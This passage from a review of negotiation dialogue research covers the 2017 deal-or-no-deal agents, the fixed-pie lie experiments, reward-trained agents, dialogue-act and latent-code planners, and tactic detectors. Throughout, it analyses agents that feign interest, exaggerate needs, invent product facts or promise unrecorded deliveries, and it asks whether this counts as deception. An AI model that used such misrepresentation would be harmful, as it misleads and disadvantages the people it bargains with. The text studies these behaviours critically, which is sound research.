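Nobody appears to have published any of these tests on the 2017 agents, although Lewis and colleagues released their code and data. The nearest work uses language models. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) examines how players in the same book, hat and ball game mislead each other about what the items are worth. It includes 3,372 dialogues from the game, 99.8% of which ended in agreement. Its measure, belief misalignment, is how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth. This could be used to detect that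 a demand for books had misled someone, but not whether the agent made the demand in order to drop it later.

### Pretending to want the same things

There is better evidence that feigned interest works when a person designs the tactic. In *The Misrepresentation Game* (2016), Gratch, Nazari and Johnson asked which lie about preferences would gain a negotiator the most while the other side still believed the deal was fair.

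In one example, a man and a woman are dividing three apples and three oranges. Every piece of fruit is worth $5 to him. She wants only the apples, which are worth $10 each to her. If both are honest, she takes two apples and he takes the rest, and each gets $20. If she says she likes all fruit equally, she can propose to keep the apples and leave him the oranges. This looks to him like $15 each, but she gets $30. Because she has feigned interest in the oranges, leaving them to him looks like a concession.

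In the general version, a_i is how much the liar really values issue i, b_i is how much the opponent values it, and c_i is how much the liar claims to value it. The liar would receive a quantity x_i of each issue and the opponent y_i. The liar chooses the claims c to make the true payoff Σ a_i x_i as large as possible, on the condition that the deal looks efficient and that

Σ c_i x_i ≤ Σ b_i y_i

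so that, going by the claims, the liar gets no more than the opponent. Gratch and colleagues assume that each player simply ranks the issues, giving the least important a weight of 1, the next 2, and so on. If there is also an equal quantity of every issue, the best lie is c = b, which means claiming exactly the opponent's preferences. They call this the fixed-pie lie, because it makes the negotiation look like a contest over a fixed sum. People tend to assume that anyway, so they are inclined to believe it.

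Five issues give 14,400 possible pairs of rankings. The lie did at least as well as honesty in all of them when the liar knew the opponent's ranking, but honesty sometimes did better when the liar had to discover that ranking by asking questions and reveal something in return each time.

Gratch and colleagues tested whether people would fall for the lie by showing 75 Mechanical Turk workers a scripted negotiation over fruit and asking whether they would accept the final offer, which was the same in every version. The acceptance rate was 88% when the opponent had used the fixed-pie lie, 58% when it had described its preferences honestly, and 56% when it had revealed nothing. People rated the offer's fairness at 3.73 out of 5 after the lie and 2.81 after the honest description, but trusted the two opponents about equally.

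The "honest" opponent in this experiment told the truth but still made a lopsided offer. The result therefore shows that a lie can conceal greed, but not that liars do better than honest negotiators who ask for a fair share. The participants also read a conversation instead of bargaining themselves.

*Fixed-pie Lie in Action* (Nazari, Lucas and Gratch, 2017) addressed both problems. People had ten minutes to divide bars of gold, silver, copper and iron with an agent on a website, and could make offers, ask about preferences and send emojis. Gold was worth the most to the person and the least to the agent, and iron the reverse. Some agents told the truth about this, and others claimed to share the person's preferences. Separately, some agents insisted on at least 50% of the two sides' combined points and others on at least 60%. This design distinguishes the effect of a greedy demand from the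 effect of a false preference, which the other 2017 evidence does not.

Across 212 negotiations, people most resisted the truthful agent that insisted on 60%. They made the most counter-offers to it and were least satisfied with the result. They accepted the same demand more readily from the lying agent and rated that agent as more honest than the truthful one. Lying gained little for agents that settled for 50%, and people rated the liar as less honest.

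A second experiment raised the demands to 69% and 76%. People made an average of 1.9 counter-offers to the liars and 3.2 to the truthful agents, but the lie no longer made them more satisfied. Of roughly 110 negotiations, 18 ended without a deal. Since the researchers had fixed the minimum share each agent would accept, these figures measure how much resistance the lie removed more than how many points it was worth.

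A sceptical partner can defend against this tactic by testing the claim. In the fruit example, the man can offer to take all the apples and leave the woman the oranges. If she likes all fruit equally, this should make no difference to her. But the oranges are worthless to her, so she has to accept a loss or go back on what she said. Nazari and colleagues found that few of their participants tried this defence.

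### Learning to mislead when it pays, and when it doesn't

Researchers had programmed the lies those agents told. In 2014, Efstathiou and Lemon built a trading agent that learned from reward when to use its lines about needing wheat, rock or sheep. They also trained a version without the lines, a comparison that Lewis and colleagues left out.

The agent won about 10 percentage points more of its games when it had the lines. The abstract's larger figure, an additional 15.47% of games, is the increase in the agent's lead over its opponent, from 3.9 to 19.4 percentage points.

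The opponents in the two versions also differed, since only the second treated the agent's statements as true. Efstathiou and Lemon argue that this was reasonable. They tested the agent without its statements about what it needed against opponents that always refused to give up one resource and otherwise traded at random. The agent won 50.0% of games when the opponent withheld wheat, which both players needed, and 53.4% when it withheld rock, which only the agent needed. Those opponents did nearly as well as the carefully written rule-based one, so a player who hears "I really need rock" and starts withholding rock is not obviously making a mistake.

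The agent still won 53.2% of games when the opponent might notice the manipulation and refuse to trade again. When being noticed meant losing immediately, it won only 36.1%. Efstathiou and Lemon point out that an agent that never used the manipulative lines should do about as well as the version without them, which won 49.5%. They had trained the agent that won 36.1% for 350,000 games instead of 1.5 million, and expected it to improve. Its repeated lie about needing sheep is therefore poor evidence that lying helped. It does show that training by reward can produce an agent that lies even when lying makes it lose more often, at least for a while.

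Lying seems to give current language models a small advantage. *PieArena* (2026) analysed 3,270 negotiations over several issues that ended in a deal. A side that told 0.575 more lies per message than its opponent, a difference of one standard deviation, tended to get about 1.9 percentage points more of the gains. This correlation covers only completed deals, so it excludes any negotiations that broke down because of a lie.

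### Intent, effect and the word "deceive"

Whether the 2017 agents deceived anyone depends partly on how deceit is defined. In ordinary use, a person who deceives wants the listener to believe something the speaker knows is false. Lewis and colleagues adopt a similar standard when they say that deceit requires hypothesising about another's beliefs. Their evidence does not meet that standard, because they show what the agent wrote and scored but not whether it represented the person's beliefs. The agent could have scored well by demanding books even if it had learned only which replies tend to follow which demands.

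Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. This definition avoids the question of what a program believes or wants. They count the 2017 agents among their examples, and the agents were clearly pursuing points rather than truth. But "systematically" implies a regular pattern, and Lewis and colleagues do not report how often the agents feigned interest. The definition also requires false beliefs, and nobody asked the people afterwards what they thought the agent had wanted. The case therefore remains unproven even under a definition designed to include programs.

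Park and colleagues nevertheless write that the agent had a "deceptive plan" to feign interest and later pretend to compromise. Their definition doesn't require a plan, and the printed dialogue doesn't show that the agent had one. The original claim also appears in *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, which quotes it as a reason to worry about companies' conversational programs and then sets out when it would be unethical for a program to lie to people.

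In research on human bargaining, Croson and colleagues define deception more broadly, as transmitting information that implicitly encourages another party to draw wrong conclusions. The demand for the books qualifies because it encouraged the person to think that the agent wanted them, and so does the person's complaint about the ball. Under this definition the 2017 claim is true but unremarkable, since many ordinary opening bids would also qualify. A buyer who starts low encourages the seller to think that the buyer won't pay more.

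For someone worried about being misled, a program's effect matters more than its inner workings. The 2014 trading agent, for example, saw only its own cards and kept no estimate of what its opponent held, wanted or believed, yet its statements reliably led the opponent to trade badly. Efstathiou and Lemon's later paper, *Learning Better Trading Dialogue Policies by Inferring Opponent Preferences*, describes an agent that traded more successfully when it had an estimate of its opponent's hidden goals. Such an agent is closer to what Lewis and colleagues meant by deceit, although estimating what an opponent wants is not the same as estimating what the opponent believes.

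## Choosing the move first: coarse dialogue acts

The 2017 agents expressed their offers only in words, so researchers had to guess the move behind each sentence. An agent that chose its move before wording it would be easier to examine. He et al. built such agents in 2018, mainly because the word-by-word model they had trained on the Craigslist dialogues bargained badly. As the buyer of a fitness tracker listed at $60, that model offered $52, then agreed to pay $60 when the seller repeated the asking price.

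The modular agent has three parts. A parser reduces the incoming message to a coarse dialogue act, a manager chooses the act for the reply, and a generator finds a sentence to express it. A coarse dialogue act consists of an intent, such as propose or agree, and any details that go with it, such as a price. It is coarse because it keeps the main point of a message and drops the rest.

### One message through the three modules

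Suppose the agent is selling the ten-year-old television from the earlier example, listed at $275. The buyer writes that $275 is a little high for a set that old, asks the seller to lower the price, and ends with "How about 150?"

The parser involves no learning. It looks for prices and key words, then applies an ordered list of rules and takes the first intent that fits. Any number with a dollar sign counts as a price. The 150 in the buyer's message has no dollar sign, so the parser checks whether the words on either side of it also appear next to known prices in the training data, and whether it is at most 1.5 times the listing price, or $412.50. A message is labelled propose if it contains the first price in the conversation, counter if it gives a new price, and insist if it repeats the previous offer. The buyer's message becomes propose(150), which leaves out the complaint about the television's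 age.

These rules are crude. A message that starts with a word like "what" or "do" is an inquire. The reply to an inquire is an inform whatever it contains, so a seller who answers that the screen is perfect gets the same code as one who admits it is cracked. The human seller's "There aren't any scratches or problems" also contains "n't", one of the patterns for disagree, so its label depends on which rule comes first. He and colleagues accept this because they want the parser to capture only the outline of the conversation.

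The manager is a recurrent neural network that never sees the words of the conversation. It receives the scenario, c, and the acts so far, and gives a probability for each possible next act:

p(z_t | z_1, …, z_{t−1}, c)

Here z_t is the act at turn t. The system rescales prices so that the agent's own target is 1 and its bottom line is 0, and rounds them to two decimal places. He et al. set the seller's bottom line at 70% of the listing price, which is $192.50 for the television. The buyer's $150 becomes (150 − 192.5) / 82.5, or −0.52. The human seller in the original dialogue answered with $245, or 0.64 on this scale. If the manager makes the same choice, it outputs only two symbols, "counter" and "0.64". The scale lets the manager apply what it learns from a cheap television to an expensive flat.

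The generator doesn't compose anything. It has a database of messages that people wrote in the training dialogues, each stored with the message before it and the acts for both. An empty slot replaces each price, so "How about $150?" becomes "How about", a slot and a question mark. To express the counter-offer, the generator

1. keeps only the stored counters that answered a propose;
2. ranks them by how closely the message before each one resembles the buyer's message, counting shared words and giving rarer words more weight;
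3. samples one of the top few, favouring common word sequences;
4. puts $245 in the slot.

The buyer's remark about the television's age can matter again in the second step, because the generator compares the full wording and so may find a reply that someone once gave to a similar complaint.

### Imitation, reward or rules

He et al. built the manager in three ways. The simplest was imitation, in which they ran the parser over the human dialogues and trained the manager to predict the next act.

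They then used reinforcement learning to train three copies of this manager in 5,000 simulated dialogues with a frozen imitation model. One copy was rewarded for its own utility, another for fairness (a small gap between the two sides' utilities), and the third for the number of messages exchanged. Each copy received −1 if the two sides failed to agree.

In the third version, a simple model predicts the next intent from the preceding ones, and hand-written rules supply the price. The agent always counters halfway between the two sides' current prices, so if those are $275 and $150, it proposes $212.50. It rejects a formal offer worse than its bottom line and accepts any other. For DealOrNoDeal, the agent keeps an estimate of what each item is worth to the partner. When the two sides disagree, it gives up the item it values least relative to the partner's estimated value, and asks for one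 that seems worthless to the partner.

The reward-trained managers learn by the same general method as the 2017 agent. He and colleagues print the update with a minus sign, which would make successful acts less likely and is presumably a slip. The version that does what they describe is

θ ← θ + η Σ_i (r − b) ∇ log p(a_i | a_1, …, a_{i−1}, c)

where θ stands for the manager's parameters, η for the size of the step, a_i for each symbol the manager produced, r for the final reward and b for the average reward so far. Suppose b is −0.1 and the seller's reward is utility. A sale at $245 gives it about 0.28, so "counter" and "0.64" each get a weight of 0.38 and become more likely in that situation. If the buyer walks away instead, the weight is −0.9 and both become less likely.

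In the 2017 agent, an update of this kind also changed the probability of words such as "the". Here θ contains only the manager's parameters, and the parser's rules and the generator's database stay fixed. The update can change how often the agent makes a counteroffer and at what price, but it can't garble the agent's sentences, because people wrote them all.

The manager can still learn to repeat the same move, even when the wording varies and makes sense. One agent trained for long conversations offered $36 for the $60 fitness tracker, and the seller called this far too low. The agent then asked "how about 36?", apologised after another refusal, asked whether the seller would accept 36, and finally submitted $36 as a formal offer.

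### Ratings and results with people

He and colleagues randomly paired Mechanical Turk workers with one of nine agents or with another worker. Each worker then rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had shown "reasonable human behavior". The table below gives the Craigslist results. We calculated the last column ourselves, as explained later.

| Agent | Human-likeness | Utility | Agreement | Messages per talk | Payoff per talk with failures at −1 |
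|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% | 10.2 | −0.15 |
| Words, imitation | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% | 7.8 | −0.49 |
| Acts, imitation | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% | 14.0 | −0.11 |
| Acts, price rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% | 11.4 | −0.08 |
| Words, utility reward | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% | 2.5 | −0.38 |
| Acts, utility reward | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% | 6.7 | −0.56 |
| Words, fairness reward | 1.8 | −0.62 | 75% | 9.4 | −0.72 |
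| Acts, fairness reward | 3.0 | −0.28 | 68% | 7.1 | −0.51 |
| Words, length reward | 1.9 | −0.79 | 85% | 13.8 | −0.82 |
| Acts, length reward | 3.0 | 0.89 | 40% | 11.8 | −0.24 |

The modular design clearly kept the language from degrading. The three most common sentences made up 81.6% of the output of the word model trained for utility, and 100% for the word models trained for fairness and length. The utility-trained model almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. The length-trained model, playing the buyer, repeatedly wrote to the seller that the tracker was "in good condition condition". Act agents trained with the same rewards scored more than a point higher for human-likeness, though still well below people.

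The paper contradicts itself about which imitation model behaved more like people. The text says that the word model better matched human dialogue length and utility, while the caption to the results says that act models matched people better on all metrics. The reported numbers support neither statement. On both Craigslist and DealOrNoDeal, the act model was closer to people in utility and fairness, and the word model was closer in length. The act model was closer in agreement on Craigslist, and the word model was closer on DealOrNoDeal. The statement in the text may be a slip, since the next sentences describe the word model's generic messages and low utility.

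### The agents still refused to budge

A utility of 1.00 means the agent got its full target price on average. But the act agent trained on utility reached a deal in only 22% of its Craigslist negotiations. Like the 2017 agent, it had practised with a partner that gave in too easily, and it learned to insist on its offer.

The reported utilities hide the cost of this, because they appear to cover agreed deals only. If failures counted as −1, the agent's successful talks would have needed an average utility of about 8 to bring the overall average up to 1.00. Assuming that the figures do leave out failed talks, the average payoff over all talks is

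payoff = A × U − (1 − A)

where A is the agreement rate and U the average utility of the agreed deals. For the utility-trained act agent, this gives 0.22 × 1.00 − 0.78, or −0.56. The agent therefore did worse, by the standard it was trained on, than the imitation manager it started from (−0.11). It also did worse than the word model that gives in too easily and the word model trained with the same reward. The agent with price rules did best at −0.08, though its lead over the imitation manager is too small to mean much.

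This ranking depends on the penalty for a failed negotiation. With no penalty, the stubborn agent averages 0.22 per negotiation and the agent with price rules 0.17, so a seller with plenty of other buyers might prefer the stubborn one. The agent with price rules does better once the penalty exceeds about 0.09.

The pattern is the same on DealOrNoDeal, and no recalculation is needed to see it. The utility-trained act agent averaged 3.3 points, compared with 5.2 for the imitation manager, so reward training lowered the score it was meant to raise.

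It is also doubtful that the act models optimised the other two rewards on Craigslist, as He and colleagues say they did. The agent trained for long conversations had shorter conversations with people than the imitation manager did. The agent trained for fairness got an average utility of −0.28, further from an even split than the imitation manager's 0.06. The fairness comparison is weaker evidence, because lopsided deals in opposite directions can average out to near zero.

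The rewards changed how the agents behaved. As a buyer, the length-trained agent phrased 42.4% of its messages as questions, compared with 30.2% for the other models. As a seller, the fairness-trained agent had no access to the buyer's target, so it tended to wait for the buyer to name a price first. These strategies make sense for their goals, and a developer can read them directly from the acts, but they didn't reliably produce the intended results with people.

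In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) reran the act agents as sellers against five programmed buyers, with 200 negotiations per pairing. The agent trained for utility made a sale in 1% of negotiations with a buyer that split the difference, in none with a buyer that conceded less, and in 11% with a buyer also trained for utility. It sold every item at the full listing price to the buyers trained for fairness and for length, which gave in.

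Later writers sometimes credit the modular design with more than these results support. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), for instance, cites it as avoiding degeneration "while achieving higher agreement rates". On Craigslist, the modular imitation agent did reach agreement more often than the word model, at 84% to 75%, but the word model reached agreement more often in all three reward-trained pairs.

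### Was the word model a fair opponent?

When He and colleagues retrained the 2017 agent for DealOrNoDeal, they left out its rollouts and the regular imitation updates that had kept its English from degrading. They also don't describe any imitation updates during reward training on Craigslist. In DealOrNoDeal, their utility-trained version reached agreement with people in 33% of talks, compared with 67.3% for the self-play agent that Lewis and colleagues tested.

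He et al. call this comparison fair, and in one sense it is, because the act agents had neither addition. The comparison is good evidence that reward training on acts doesn't need a safeguard for the language, but it doesn't show that the modular agent was better than the 2017 agent as originally built.

The comparison also changes two things at once, since the act agents choose a coarse dialogue act before a sentence and retrieve human sentences instead of composing new ones. Retrieval alone might be enough to prevent degeneration, as long as reward never alters the component that produces the sentences.

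CHAI, an agent built by Verma and colleagues that uses no dialogue acts, supports this explanation. The language model GPT-2 first learns to imitate the Craigslist dialogues. At each turn it proposes five replies, which the program combines with five possible prices. A separate network, trained on recorded human dialogues, estimates the reward from each of the 25 combinations, and the program samples one, favouring higher estimates. Sixteen volunteers each held two conversations with every agent and rated CHAI 3.47 out of 5 for human-likeness and the utility-trained act agent 2.13.

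CHAI had a much stronger language model, so the gap doesn't measure the value of acts. The volunteers also rated CHAI's fluency higher, at 4.31 to 3.56, even though the act agent used sentences written by people. Some of those sentences contained typing errors, such as "less than 1 year olf cabinet", and many didn't fit the conversation.

Using rewards to train models that generate words directly has also become less fragile. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter language model with no separate strategy module to negotiate as a buyer. Its reward was the share of the available savings it captured. The model first learned to open with very low bids, which led to deadlock between about the 12th and 20th rounds of training. It then recovered and learned to support its bids with persuasion.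 The collapse of the 2018 word models is therefore a weaker argument than it used to be for separating strategy from generation.

### Control over the price

A stronger argument is that the developer can control the strategy. The agent chooses an explicit act such as counter(245) before it sends anything, so a program can log, check or replace the act. A rule against selling the television below $192.50 takes one line of code. With a word-by-word model, the developer would have to find the price in a finished sentence and work out whether the agent is offering it, refusing it or only mentioning it. Choosing the act separately also lets the developer give the agent a new goal without retraining the generator.

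The price rules are the best evidence that this control is useful. The agent that used a simple strategy, splitting the difference, got the highest human-likeness rating of the nine and the best payoff in the table. A few common-sense rules for making concessions helped the agent more than training it through 5,000 practice negotiations with an unrealistic partner.

Yang, Chen and Narasimhan (2020), in *Improving Dialog Systems for Negotiation with Personality Modeling*, kept the three modules and gave the manager a way to look one step ahead. For each act it might choose, the program samples a sentence from the generator, predicts the opponent's response from a guess at their personality, and estimates how good the resulting position would be. It then adjusts the reward-trained manager's probabilities:

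π(a) ∝ π_RL(a) × exp(V(a) / β)

Here π_RL(a) is the manager's original probability for act a, V(a) is the average estimated value of the position after the opponent's reply, and β controls how much V(a) affects the choice. When β is small, the program almost always chooses the act with the highest V(a).

Hand-written limits still prevent the agent from making or accepting an offer beyond its bottom line. Against a mixture of seven simulated personalities, looking ahead raised the agreement rate from 47% to 56%. Most of the gain came with opponents willing to compromise. Against competitive ones, the rate rose only from 42% to 44%. Yang and colleagues didn't test the agent with people, so they couldn't tell whether people would find it less annoying than its predecessor.

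### Reasons that no strategy chose

The act counter(245) specifies a price but not the argument for it. The generator supplies the argument with the rest of the wording, drawing on sentences from workers whom He and colleagues had encouraged to embellish. On the project page, Stanford NLP's *CoCoA Collaborative Communicating Agents*, another pair of workers haggle over the same television. The seller claims to have barely used it and to be selling it because they don't watch much TV these days, neither of which is in the listing.

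Suppose the generator reuses that message to sell a different television. The manager would have chosen the price but not the reason, which would be fabricated. The manager also cannot learn to avoid such reasons, because its reward depends only on the sequence of acts, and an honest message asking for $245 is the same act as a dishonest one. If the invented reason persuades the buyer, the update credits the price.

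Transcripts from Verma and colleagues show that the act agent's borrowed sentences may not fit a new item. When a buyer asked whether a smartwatch was a Gear S2 or S3, the agent replied that it was "a full tablet" and came with the charger. Another buyer asked how much utilities cost for a flat whose listing said the tenant paid for them, and the agent answered "yes they are". The agent also said of a children's bike trailer, "i've had it for about 5 years now". A human seller might well say this, but the listing gave no age. The buyer could easily see that something was wrong with the first two answers. The third was probably just as baseless, but nothing in the conversation would reveal it.

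Promises can enter the agent's messages in the same way. The human seller who countered at $245 also offered free delivery if the buyer lived close enough, but the code for that message is only counter(245). If the generator reuses the sentence, it commits the agent to a delivery that the manager has no record of.

Researchers can also mistake a condition that came with a retrieved sentence for strategy. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the agent is buying furniture from a competitive seller and writes "i can do $46 if you split the shipping in half". They present this as the buyer adapting to a tough opponent by asking for something in return. But their system has only fifteen acts, none of which covers shipping. The manager could choose to counter at $46, but the shipping condition must have come with the retrieved sentence.

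The omitted arguments matter for bargaining as well as for honesty. *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation* (2019) describes a program that learned from human dialogues to recommend the next tactic. When it advised human sellers, their profits rose by almost 60%. A manager that handles only intents and prices cannot choose such tactics.

One remedy is to give the manager a richer set of moves. Writing them by hand takes a lot of expert work, so *METRO* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract tactics, and the order in which to use them, from transcripts. Its agent, playing the buyer on Craigslist items, succeeded in 48% of its talks with people, compared with 28% for a language model with a plain prompt. The strategy can now partly determine the kind of argument the agent makes, such as an appeal to emotion, but the agent can still invent the facts in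 that argument.

The opposite remedy is to stop the generator from adding anything. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a program sets each simulated negotiator's action and price, and a language model then writes the message and is told not to "introduce new information". This instruction cannot be applied to messages retrieved from a database of old human negotiations, because they already contain the extra claims.

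## Strategy representations learned from data

He and colleagues had to decide in advance which moves their Craigslist agent could make. They did not include offering free delivery, so the manager could neither choose that move nor learn how well it worked. Yarats and Lewis's agent for the book, hat and ball game also chooses a move before wording it, but it learns its set of possible moves from human dialogues. Each move is a numbered code, called a latent plan, that represents a message's effect on the rest of the conversation.

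### Learning the codes

The model has 50 codes for each pool of items and assigns one to every message. Messages with the same consequences should share a code, even if their wording differs. "I need one hat" and "I need two hats" are worded similarly but lead to different deals, so they should get different codes.

Yarats and Lewis chose codes that help predict the partner's reply and the deal the two would reach if they stopped talking at that point. People entered a deal only at the end of each dialogue, so Yarats and Lewis estimated the deal at every earlier point with a classifier that had already learned to read deals from transcripts. Other researchers had chosen codes that helped a network reproduce the message itself, which tends to group messages by their words.

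The networks learn by minimising

L = Σ_t { −log p(x_{t+1} | A, z_0, …, z_t) + KL[ p(a_t | A, z_0, …, z_t) ‖ π(a | A, x_0, …, x_t) ] }

over all the dialogues. Here A is the set of possible divisions of the items, x_t is a message, z_t is its code, a_t is the deal the model predicts from the codes, and π is the classifier's estimate from the full text. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The loss is large when the model gives the actual reply a low probability or predicts a different deal from the classifier. The model sees earlier messages only as codes when it makes these predictions. A choice among 50 codes carries less than six bits of information, so a code has little room for anything that doesn't affect the reply or the deal.

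Training goes through each human dialogue as follows:

1. For the current message, try all 50 codes and work out how well each one predicts the reply and the estimated deal.
2. Multiply that by the probability that an encoder, a network that reads the message and the item counts, gives to the code. Keep the code with the highest product.
3. Do the same for the next message, until the dialogue ends.
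4. Adjust the networks so that the chosen codes better predict what followed and the encoder gives them higher probabilities.

After enough passes, every message in the data has a code, and two more networks learn to negotiate using these codes. A generator learns to turn a code and the conversation so far into a sentence. It receives neither the agent's point values nor the item counts, so it relies on the code to determine what to request. A planner, which receives the values, learns to choose the next code. It needs separate training because the codes in the data depend on replies that a live agent hasn't received yet.

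During reward training, the agent negotiates with another model and receives its score as the reward, as in the 2017 work, but the updates change only the planner. The agent can therefore learn to ask for the hat more often without changing how it phrases the request.

### Results with programs and with people

Trained only by imitation, the new agent averaged 6.75 points over 1,000 negotiations with a word-by-word model. The word-by-word model scored 5.33 against a copy of itself. A version with codes but without the separate stage for learning them scored 4.68, so codes alone did not help.

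The codes also improved rollouts, the simulated continuations that the 2017 agent used to compare candidate messages. Ten sampled messages may all ask for the same hat in different words, so that choosing among them makes little difference. Yarats and Lewis instead had the agent take the most probable distinct codes and generate one message for each. Against an opponent without rollouts, this scored 8.41, compared with 7.81 for ordinary rollouts and 5.08 for none.

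In 1,415 dialogues on Mechanical Turk, people negotiated with one of six agents or with each other. They rated their partner's language from 1 to 5.

| Method | Score, word by word | Score, codes | Language, word by word | Language, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.30 | 5.42 | 3.56 | 3.68 |
| Reward training | 6.01 | 6.26 | 3.52 | 3.60 |
| Rollouts | 6.99 | 7.45 | 3.43 | 3.55 |

People paired with people scored 6.64 and rated each other's language 3.85. The agents with codes did better in all six comparisons, but the imitation agent's lead fell from 1.4 points against a program to 0.12 against people. Yarats and Lewis report no margins of error for these scores, and each pairing had about 200 dialogues if they were split evenly, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Six differences in the same direction are stronger evidence than any one of them.

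Applying reward training only to the planner also reduced repetition. The agent sent the same message twice in 1% of its dialogues with another program, compared with 12% for an agent trained with the 2017 method. This measure counts only exact repeats, so it misses demands repeated in different words. The reward-trained agent with codes may still have repeated its demands this way, since its dialogues with people averaged 6.5 turns, compared with 4.0 for the word-by-word agent.

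This agent composes new sentences, unlike the retrieval agent of He and colleagues. In 1,000 dialogues with another model, 60% of its distinct messages did not appear in the training data, compared with 18% for its opponent. It also contradicted itself more often, for example by saying it needed the hat and then offering it, though only in about 1% of messages.

### Sincere and insincere requests can share a code

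A code stands for an effect, so a player who wants the hat and one who asks for it only to give it up later should have the same code, as long as the partner reacts in the same way. We can test this by following the training procedure.

For a pool of two books, a hat and two balls, one code produced the message "i need the hat . you can have all the books and the balls". Suppose two players send this message after identical conversations, but the hat is worth 6 points to one and nothing to the other. The encoder reads only the message and the item counts, so it gives both messages the same code probabilities. The classifier estimates the deal from the words and the counts, so its estimate is also the same. The partner cannot see the speaker's values, so the reply cannot depend on them either. The two messages might still get different codes if the partners answered differently, but the code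 does not depend on whether the speaker meant what they said.

Yarats and Lewis give an example dialogue in which this matters. Two agents had to divide a book, a hat and four balls. For one agent, the book was worth 9 points, the hat 1 and the balls nothing. For its opponent, the hat was worth 6 and each ball 1. Both agents wrote that they needed the hat. The first agent demanded the hat and the book. When the opponent refused, it wrote "Then no deal", but shortly afterwards it gave up the hat in exchange for the book. It scored 9 and the opponent scored 10.

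The hat was worth something to the first agent, so its interest was not quite feigned, but "need" was an exaggeration and the agent did not carry out its threat. The conversation could have gone the same way if the hat had been worth nothing to it. Yarats and Lewis don't print the codes behind these messages, so we can't tell whether the two requests had the same code.

A developer could still catch some insincere requests by comparing the code with the agent's item values. The developer would sample a few messages from each code, note which items they ask for, and flag the code whenever the planner chooses it for an agent that gets no value from those items. This check could run before the agent writes anything, but it would require interpreting a new set of 50 codes for every pool, and it would flag greedy opening bids along with planned pretences.

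### Codes that predict the message itself

*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) uses a more direct method on the same game. Its model reads the conversation, picks a combination of codes and learns to reproduce the human reply from them. Reward training then changes only how the model picks codes, so it uses the score to adjust one decision per message instead of one per word. This makes it easier to learn which decisions were good.

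Against a simulated partner, the best agent with codes averaged 7.27 points after reward training, slightly less than the 7.61 of a word-by-word agent. But the word-by-word agent used only five distinct replies across all the test scenarios, because it had learned that the partner would give in if it demanded the hat and the ball several times. The agent with codes used 202 distinct replies. Its perplexity on human dialogues was 6.14, compared with 8.23 for the word-by-word agent, so its language had drifted less.

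Zhao and colleagues also added a term to the training loss to keep the choice of codes from becoming too certain. Without it, the score fell from 7.27 to 4.23, because the agent rarely tried anything new during reward training. They did not test the agents with people, so it is unclear whether the more varied agent would have made better deals.

A drawback of this approach, as Zhan and colleagues point out, is that the codes have no labels showing which strategy they represent. Researchers who wanted to study or control persuasion therefore often went back to named tactics and learned from data when to use them.

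### Tactics that a word count can detect

Much of this work took its labels from *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation*, which lists fifteen tactics for sellers, including describing the product, embellishing it, building rapport, negotiating side offers and showing dominance. Programs detect most of these tactics from the words in a message. A mention of a relative or friend counts towards building rapport, and a phrase such as "throw in" or "deliver" counts as a side offer. For embellishment, a classifier compares the message with the product description. This label comes closest to marking a fabricated claim, but the classifier cannot tell whether an added detail is true.

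The coach's advice could encourage sellers to make things up. In one version of the experiment, sellers got a fixed list of tips, including that they could refuse a low offer by saying "my wife/husband won't let me go that low", whether or not they had a spouse. In another version, a program suggested tactics during the conversation. When it advised a Toyota seller to add something free, the seller offered "the roof rack as a bonus", although the listing mentioned no roof rack. Of the sellers given fixed tips, 51% completed a sale, compared with 66% of those given no advice and 83% of those given live suggestions.

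Zhou, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Non-Collaborative Dialog Systems with Explicit Semantic and Strategic Dialog History*, built these tactics into an agent that plays the seller. The agent takes in the conversation, along with the dialogue acts and tactics that detectors find in each message. It then predicts which tactics to use next and writes a new reply.

The agent tracks the acts and tactics with two finite-state transducers, each a set of states connected by arrows. A new act or tactic moves the transducer along an arrow, and each state holds probabilities for what comes next. Training starts with one state and repeatedly splits a state according to what led into it, choosing the split that makes the next step most predictable. The researchers set the number of states.

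With this history, the agent predicted the next tactics with 61.9% accuracy, compared with 57.2% when a recurrent network tracked the history and 38.4% with no history. It missed many rarer tactics. Fifty people bargained with the systems as buyers and rated the full system 2.6 out of 5 for persuasiveness, against 1.8 for the version without a history. The full system also sold at higher prices, 0.84 against 0.62 on the paper's normalised scale.

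In one example, the agent is selling a bicycle tyre kit that the advertisement calls new. When a buyer asks how old it is, the agent replies, "I only had it for months." The system without a history answers that it is a year old. Neither answer comes from the advertisement. The transducer's most likely act at that point is "inform", which would fit a true answer equally well.

In another conversation about the kit, the agent asks for $37.60 and adds, "I will deliver to you." The transducer gives "negotiate side offers" the highest probability. This improves on the coarse acts because someone reading the program's log could tell that the agent had probably promised something besides a price, though not what it had promised or whether the seller could keep the promise.

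*DialoGraph* (Joshi, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) replaced the transducers with a graph. Each tactic in each message becomes a point, with arrows to all the tactics in later messages. A network learns how much weight to give each arrow, then predicts the next tactics and dialogue act, writes the reply and estimates the final price. A developer can inspect the weights. In one conversation, for example, the tactics used before the first price offer had almost no influence on those used after it.

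The graph predicted tactics better than the transducers, but a transformer, another kind of neural network, did about as well from the plain sequence. Joshi and colleagues also ran 90 dialogues with people, about 20 per system, and measured the sale price on a scale from 0 at the buyer's target to 1 at the listing price. DialoGraph averaged 0.49, the transducer system 0.25 and the transformer −0.07. The scale is very sensitive when the target is close to the listing price. For the tyre kit, with a target of $36, a $1 change in the sale price moves the result by 0.25, about the difference between the DialoGraph and transducer averages. With so few dialogues, these results are weak evidence that using the graph improves bargaining.

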